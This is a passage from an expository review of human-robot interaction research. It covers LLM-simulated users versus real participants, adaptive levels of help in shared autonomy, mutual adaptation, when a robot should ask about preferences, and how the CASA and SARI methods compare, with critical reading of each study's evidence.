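The simulated people described so far follow a formula or a fixed rule. Some researchers now have a language model play the person instead. It can ask questions, reject advice and change its mind, none of which the choice model covers. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such simulated people to test AI assistants that watch someone doing a task and advise them. The assistant has to judge from the video what the person is doing and how much help they need.

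Part of the study takes place in a simulated kitchen, where a language model plays a character with an assigned level of skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. At certain points the program forces a mistake, such as forgetting a step or serving raw food, to test whether the assistant detects it.

Forty-five people also cooked in this kitchen, using a keyboard and without being forced to make mistakes. Each played four rounds alone, then nine with three anonymous assistants.

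| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Messages per 100 time steps | 0.39 | 16.1 |
| Assistant's messages answered within ten steps | 2% | 79% |
| Task success, lower to higher skill | 50% to 79% | 25% to 100% |
| Efficiency, cautious to faster users | 74% to 76% | 10% to 12% |

People mostly cooked in silence, while the simulated users sent messages about 40 times as often. The researchers had counted time differently for the two groups, but when it is counted the same way, the ratio is still 30. Zheng and colleagues suggest this happens because their program keeps asking the language model whether to send a message. An assistant that relies on the user's answers to learn what they want would look much better in this simulation than with people who rarely answer.

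According to the paper, the simulated users reproduce most human behaviours, but its similarity score is sometimes high despite large differences. For skill, trust, speed and tolerance for interruptions, the score compares only the differences between groups. Efficiency was 2.3 points higher for faster people than for cautious ones, and 1.6 points higher for the corresponding simulated users, which gives a similarity of 0.82 out of 1. Yet people were about seven times as efficient as the simulated users. The forced mistakes probably explain some of that gap, since they slowed down only the simulated users.

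The comparison of skill is also indirect. For people, it is between the first and last rounds they played alone, which measures the effect of a little practice, while for simulated users it is between a character described as a novice and one described as an expert. Success changed much more for simulated users, from 25% to 100%, than for people, but nobody knows how much real novices and experts would have differed.

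People also made mistakes that the simulated users could not make. In 55 rounds that people played alone, an audit assisted by a language model found 112 errors of the kinds the program can force and 51 others, 30 of which were problems with the controls. A simulated user gives commands such as "go to the nearest pan", so it never presses the wrong key. Simulated users therefore lack the clumsiness at the controls that a robot has to separate from a person's preferences.

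In the rounds with real people, the researchers had language models score the quality of each assistant's advice and checked whether the participant preferred the assistant with the higher score. The scores matched participants' preferences 78.5% of the time, which is the study's headline figure. This supports the scoring method but doesn't show whether assistants would rank in the same order with simulated users as with people.

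The scores may not match. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues kept the assistant the same and changed the language model that played the user. The share of tasks completed in time was 29% with one model, 23% and 21% with two others, and 2% with a smaller model. Such a score therefore depends on the simulated user as well as the assistant.

A larger study measured this effect on scores in customer-service tasks that didn't involve robots, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant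 information at once and stay polite, and they rarely complained.

In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed one model simulating users to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to real people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

The main comparison used only one agent, so it cannot show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. If every agent gained 14 points, their ranking would stay the same. But an agent that is especially good at drawing out missing information gets little benefit from that skill when a customer volunteers everything, so a simulation could rank it too low. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks with the same agents and reporting whether the ranking holds.

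## Trials in which the robot acts on its estimates

A robot estimates what people want and how skilled they are to make better decisions, such as which route to take or how much to help. But a more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose a shortcut through a restricted area is worth 1 if the driver doesn't mind the area and −5 if they do, while the long route is worth 0 either way. If the robot assigns probability p to the driver not minding, the shortcut's expected value is p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 83%. When the driver doesn't mind, an inference method that raises p from 60% to 80% improves the estimate, but the robot still takes the long route.

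Estimating how people differ is also pointless if the same action is best for everyone. The most a robot can gain by adapting to each person is

gain = average value when each person gets the option that is best for them − average value of the best single option for everyone.

A trial has to compare the adaptive robot with one that treats everyone alike, preferably the best such robot. People also improve with practice, so better performance after the robot adapts isn't enough to show that the adaptation helped.

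### How much to help

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot both control the robot's motion. Beginners hit obstacles if the robot doesn't help enough, but too much help slows experts down. In *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy* (2017), Milliken and Hollinger studied how much the robot should help, using a simulated robot that people drove from a keyboard.

Their robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when something important is hidden. Here, the robot doesn't know whether the driver is a beginner or an expert. After each map, it observes whether the map was easy or hard and whether the driver hit no obstacles, a few or many. It then chooses one of four controllers for the next map (LeastHelp, SomeHelp, MoreHelp or MostHelp), picking the one with the highest expected long-run reward given its current belief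 about the driver. The researchers set all the probabilities and rewards by hand.

The controllers slow the robot near obstacles and steer it away from them. They combine the two steering commands as

turn = u × (driver's turn) + w × (1 − u) × (turn away from the obstacle),

where u rises from 0 to 1 while the driver holds a steering key, so a persistent driver can always override the robot. The weight w is 0 for LeastHelp and 2 for MostHelp.

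Fourteen people drove 30 maps while the robot chose the controller. People the robot rated as more likely to be beginners hit more obstacles (r² = 0.41) and took longer (r² = 0.43). Neither result is an independent check on the ratings, because the robot had used the collisions to estimate skill and gave suspected beginners a controller that slowed them down.

Everyone then drove five new maps twice, once with LeastHelp and once with MostHelp. MostHelp reduced the average number of collisions from 3.1 to 1.6 (p = 0.033), but people pressed the keys for 72 seconds instead of 56 (p = 0.008). The researchers also split the drivers into beginners and experts according to the robot's belief late in the first 30 maps.

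| Effect of MostHelp compared with LeastHelp | 4 beginners | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Extra driving time | 7.5 s | 7.9 s |
| Collision cost above which MostHelp is worthwhile | 2.1 s | 11.3 s |

The last row is the extra time divided by the collisions avoided. If a collision is as bad as losing one second, everyone should get LeastHelp, and if it is as bad as losing 20 seconds, everyone should get MostHelp. Knowing a driver's skill is useful only if a collision is as bad as losing between about 2 and 11 seconds. At 5 seconds, giving each group its better controller instead of giving everyone LeastHelp would gain an average of about 3 seconds per driver over five maps, which took about 90 seconds in total. These figures are rough because there were only four beginners and the extra time was not statistically significant.

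Comparing two fixed controllers shows where adapting could help, but not whether the adaptive robot does help. *Modeling Human Expertise for Providing Adaptive Levels of Robot Shared Autonomy* (Milliken, 2017) compared the adaptive robot with both fixed controllers in a trial with 28 people. Each person drove the same ten maps with no help (still called LeastHelp), with MostHelp and with the adaptive robot, in varying order. The adaptive robot now also estimated skill from signs such as driving too fast near a goal.

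Milliken reports no significant advantage for the adaptive robot in driving time or collisions. The median number of collisions was 3.5 with MostHelp and 6.5 with no help (p = 0.015). Participants also got faster with practice, as their median time for ten maps fell from 388 seconds in the first set to 344 in the second. Without the fixed controllers for comparison, a researcher could have attributed that improvement to the adaptation.

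The eight people the robot classed as beginners rated their own performance lower with the adaptive robot than with MostHelp (p = 0.016). The 20 experts rated the adaptive robot about the same as no help, which is what it usually gave them. But three of the eight beginners had reported a lot of experience with robots, video games or the controller, so the beginner label may partly reflect how the robot defined skill.

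Milliken suggests that the robot withdrew help from beginners too soon. This can happen because help prevents mistakes that the robot would use to judge skill. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of finishing a map without a collision, while a beginner has a 40% chance without help and an 80% chance with it. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that the driver is an expert, three collision-free maps with help should raise that belief to only 59%. If the robot wrongly uses the 40% figure, its belief rises to 92% and it stops helping. Milliken's robot takes the controller into account when it updates its belief, but it uses probabilities that the researcher set by hand.

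Switching controllers may also have bothered people, however well the robot timed it. In pilot trials for the first study, drivers who could not see which controller was active often became frustrated when it changed. To separate the effect of bad timing from that of switching itself, researchers could give some participants the sequence of controllers that the robot chose for someone else. If they did as well as participants whose controllers were chosen using their own estimated skill, those individual estimates would not have improved performance.

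On crowded maps, MostHelp sometimes led to more collisions than driving without help. Some of its settings came from tests on simulated drivers, which Milliken had modelled on data from the first study, including data from only four beginners.

### Whose plan to follow

A robot can sometimes detect that a person has chosen a poor way to do a task, such as grasping an object where it will slip. The robot can then do what the person wants, follow its own plan, or follow its own plan only with people who seem willing to change. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) compared these three policies on a robot arm that people steered with a joystick.

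The robot estimates the person's current goal and their adaptability, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal when they see it heading there. Suppose it starts by treating adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely. If the person sees where the robot is going and keeps steering the other way, the robot multiplies the probability of each adaptability by one minus that adaptability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Its average estimate of adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and then to 0.17 if the person resists again.

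In the experiment, the robot had to clear two bottles from a table. The researchers gave it a reward of 11 for reaching the better bottle first, 10 for the other, and a penalty of up to 0.32 for each time step of disagreement with the person. Insisting on the better bottle gains at most 1, so it is worthwhile only if the disagreement lasts no more than about three steps. With these rewards, the simulated robot sometimes reached the better bottle first even with a user who never adapted, because by the time it recognised that the user was stubborn, it was already close to that bottle and carried on.

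Each of the 51 participants said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of the three robots.

| Robot | Reached the better bottle | Trust compared with the robot that estimates adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the better bottle | Every time | Lower (p = 0.010) |
| Estimates adaptability | With 9 of 16 people on the last attempt | |
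| Follows the person | Never with 15 of 17 people | No significant difference |

If only reward mattered, the best robot would ignore people and have no reason to estimate anything, so the case for adapting depends on trust. The researchers told participants in the two groups with a responsive robot that it "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they describe no such warning for the group whose robot always ignored them. Some of the difference in trust may come from that group's surprise at being ignored. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) report in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* that a similar robot also improved teamwork compared with one that only adapted to the person, while keeping people's trust.

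The measure of reward also reflects the robot's objective, not the participant's. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and one was better only because the researchers had assigned it a higher reward. Someone who gave way to the robot may have trusted its judgement, or may never have cared which bottle went first. The robot would estimate high adaptability in both cases, even though the second person might resist strongly if the outcome mattered to them. Researchers could test this by paying participants more if the robot takes the bottle the participant chose.

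### When to ask

A robot can ask about a person's preference instead of acting on an uncertain estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the driver doesn't mind the restricted area and a 40% chance that the driver does. The shortcut is again worth 1 if the driver doesn't mind and −5 if the driver does, and the long route is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.2 for the time and annoyance.

| Choice | Expected value |
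|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 |
| Take the long route | 0 |
| Ask, if answers are always right | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Ask, if one answer in five is wrong | 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = −0.12 |

After asking, the robot takes the shortcut if the driver says the area doesn't matter, and the long route otherwise. Acting on the more probable explanation without asking would be the worst choice, because it leads to the shortcut. The robot should ask if the answers are reliable, but if one answer in five is wrong, it should take the long route without asking. The best choice changes at an error rate of about 15%, since asking is worth 0.4 − 2.6 × (error rate).

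How reliably a person answers therefore affects the decision even when the robot's belief about their preferences stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues' participants answered comparisons almost perfectly, so a robot could reasonably ask questions that easy. The robot could estimate a person's error rate by repeating some questions, but someone who misreads a question the same way both times would look reliable.

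The value of asking also depends on which drivers answer wrongly. If only drivers who mind the area give wrong answers one time in five, asking is worth 0, because each wrong answer sends the robot through an area the driver wants it to avoid. If only drivers who don't mind it answer wrongly, asking is worth 0.28, because the robot just misses some shortcuts. A question that people tend to misread as "May I go this way?" could therefore be worse than one they misread just as often in the other direction.

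Asking also becomes more valuable if the robot can reuse the answer. With one answer in five wrong, the answer is worth 0.08 per trip, so it takes three trips to make up for the 0.2 lost by asking. In practice the benefit could be larger, because a driver who sees the robot crossing the area would probably object. But the robot shouldn't rely on that, since the people who supervised Teegavarapu and colleagues' robots often took over only after progress had worsened, and their corrections were imperfect.

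A belief with two separate peaks, like the one about user 07, gives the robot a reason to ask a question only if the two explanations call for different actions. Researchers could test this rule with people by comparing a robot that asks only when it calculates that asking is worthwhile with one that never asks and one that always asks. The score would need to include the time spent on questions.

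### When to distrust the model

These calculations rely on a model of how people choose. The standard model predicts that people are never more likely to choose the worse of two options than the better one, whatever the temperature. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) shows what happens when this prediction is wrong.

Ten people stacked cups into a tower with a physical Fetch robot. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. When the robot used the standard model, it predicted that people would build the unstable tower, but they built the stable one in 75% of trials. The robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and then had to replan.

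Another robot used a risk-aware model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky options. In this model, people act on distorted versions of both the probabilities and the rewards:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of (distorted probability × distorted reward).

This robot predicted that people would build the stable tower, and it reached for a cup that would help build it. People finished faster with this robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). They also felt they worked more efficiently with it, but their preference for this robot was not quite significant (p < 0.07).

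The paper also tested predictions in two online studies. In the first, 30 people decided whether to stop or accelerate at a yellow light. They faced a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red, and a fine for returning a rental car late if they stopped. Most chose to stop even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and accelerating was the better choice. In the second, 50 people chose between the two towers, and most preferred the stable one. The risk-aware model matched these choices much better than the standard model, which was almost inevitable because only the risk-aware model can assign the worse option a probability above 50%. The researchers also fitted both models to the same answers they used to score them.

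The trial with the robot is better evidence because the predictions affected how quickly people finished. However, it doesn't show that the robot needed prospect theory. Each person had already built ten practice towers, and a robot that predicted they would build their most frequent tower again might have done just as well.

The robot can avoid a person's hands without knowing why they choose the stable tower, but it needs to know why if it is also meant to learn their objective. A person who prefers 20 certain points to a one-in-five chance of 105 may have misjudged the odds, or may dislike risk. In the first case, the robot could help by telling them the odds, and in the second it should not try to change their choice.

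A robot's list of possible goals can also omit the person's actual goal. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) presents CASA, a method that withholds help when no goal on the list explains the person's movements. A robot cannot detect a missing goal just by comparing the listed goals with one another. If the movements have a probability of one in a million under goal A and one in a billion under goal B, Bayes' rule with equal priors gives A a probability of 99.9%, even if the person wants neither.

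CASA instead estimates a separate temperature β for each goal from how inefficient the person's path would be if that were the goal:

β = 2 × (extra cost of the path) / (number of time steps × number of directions of control).

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest path from the start. The robot picks the most probable goal and blends its own movement with the person's. Converted to temperature, the person's share of control is β, up to a maximum of 1. At β = 0.2, the robot has 80% of the control, and at β = 1 or above the person has all of it. (The version tested adds a small constant to the extra cost.)

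Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm with CASA, with an older method that helps more as the arm nears its predicted goal, and without help. When the robot knew the goal, people needed much less effort with CASA than without help, and CASA did about as well as the older method. When the robot didn't know the goal or the task (in one case, pouring from a cup), people made smaller errors with CASA than with the older method (p = 0.005) and needed less effort (p = 0.0005). CASA mostly didn't intervene in these cases, so the results were close to those without help. After the robot learned from five demonstrations of pouring, people needed less effort with CASA than without help (p < 0.0001).

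Because of this caution, a clumsy person may get no help even with a familiar goal. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy steering towards a known goal can look like an attempt at something new. The robot would then stop helping the people who need it most. It could reduce the problem by comparing β with the person's usual β on tasks it knows. A value of 1.5 suggests a new goal for someone who normally has 0.2, but not for someone who always has about 1.5.

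### How CASA performed in another laboratory

Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) compared their method, SARI, with CASA on a physical robot arm. SARI stores the person's earlier movements and trains one neural network to imitate them and another to detect whether the current movement resembles any of them. If it doesn't, the robot returns control to the person.

Ten people steered the arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. They tried pouring when the robot had learned only dropping, and stirring when it had learned only the other two. CASA failed to recognise that these tasks were new. Its average share of control stayed close to the researchers' 60% limit, and people took longer than they did without help (p < 0.001). SARI gave people back much more control, and nine of the ten preferred it. As in Jiang and colleagues' study, the p-values are probably too small, because each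 person contributed several attempts.

CASA's earlier success therefore depended on something that was missing from this trial. One possible reason is that dropping and pouring both begin with picking up an object and moving it to the middle of the pan, so the new task initially looked like the old one. CASA also had to learn the cost function for every task from demonstrations in this trial, whereas in its own study it started with known goals. Each method did best in the study run by its own developers, so it would be useful for a third research group to repeat the comparison.

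### Whether participants resemble the intended users

Jonnavittula and colleagues designed SARI for disabled adults who use wheelchair-mounted robot arms. But the ten people in the trial comparing SARI with CASA had no disabilities, and neither did the ten in an earlier trial. In the earlier trial, SARI matched an existing method on goals the robot knew, and opening a drawer took significantly less effort after six repetitions (p < 0.001).

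The researchers then ran a pilot with one disabled adult who uses robot arms every day. The participant watched the robot through a live video feed and pressed buttons on a web page, moving the cursor with a joystick built into their wheelchair. They dropped the lemon and poured the soup once with no help, once with CASA and once with SARI, completing six demonstrations in an hour. Both methods reduced the share of time the participant spent steering, and SARI worked against their commands less than CASA did.

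The pilot shows that the method can work with such an interface, but six demonstrations by one person are too few to show how much it helps disabled users in general. The robot also knew both tasks, so the pilot did not test unfamiliar tasks, where CASA had slowed people down. A robot that does not give back control during such a task would be hardest on someone who cannot easily reach over and correct it.

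Students may be poor substitutes for these users because they are often less practised with robot arms than someone who operates one daily, and because they can move a handheld joystick freely in several directions at once. A person who presses one button at a time produces a path of straight segments and pauses. A robot trained on joystick recordings might mistake that path for low skill or a new task. SARI's simulated users would not have revealed this problem, because their errors were random noise added to perfect commands.

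People also differ in how much errors and delays matter to them. Saving ten seconds of steering may mean little to a student in a half-hour experiment and a great deal to someone who tires quickly and needs the arm for every meal. The earlier calculations may need different weights for collisions, questions and lost time for such a user, so the best level of help could change even if the robot estimated their skill equally accurately.

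The same concern applies to the other trials. Milliken's participants were able-bodied and in their mid-twenties on average, and Zurek and colleagues' mostly had technical training. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited volunteers from the local community to test a robot arm meant for people with limited arm movement.

Intended users may be too few or too busy for a trial with dozens of people, but researchers can learn a lot from one person over many sessions. Suppose a participant uses the arm on 12 days, and the researchers randomly pick six for the adaptive robot and use the best fixed level of help on the other six. If the two robots worked equally well, the chance of every adaptive day going better than every fixed day would be about 0.1%, because there are 924 ways to pick the six days. Random selection also prevents steady improvement with practice from consistently favouring either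 robot. The result would apply only to that person, so the researchers would have to repeat the trial with others whose disabilities and controls differ.
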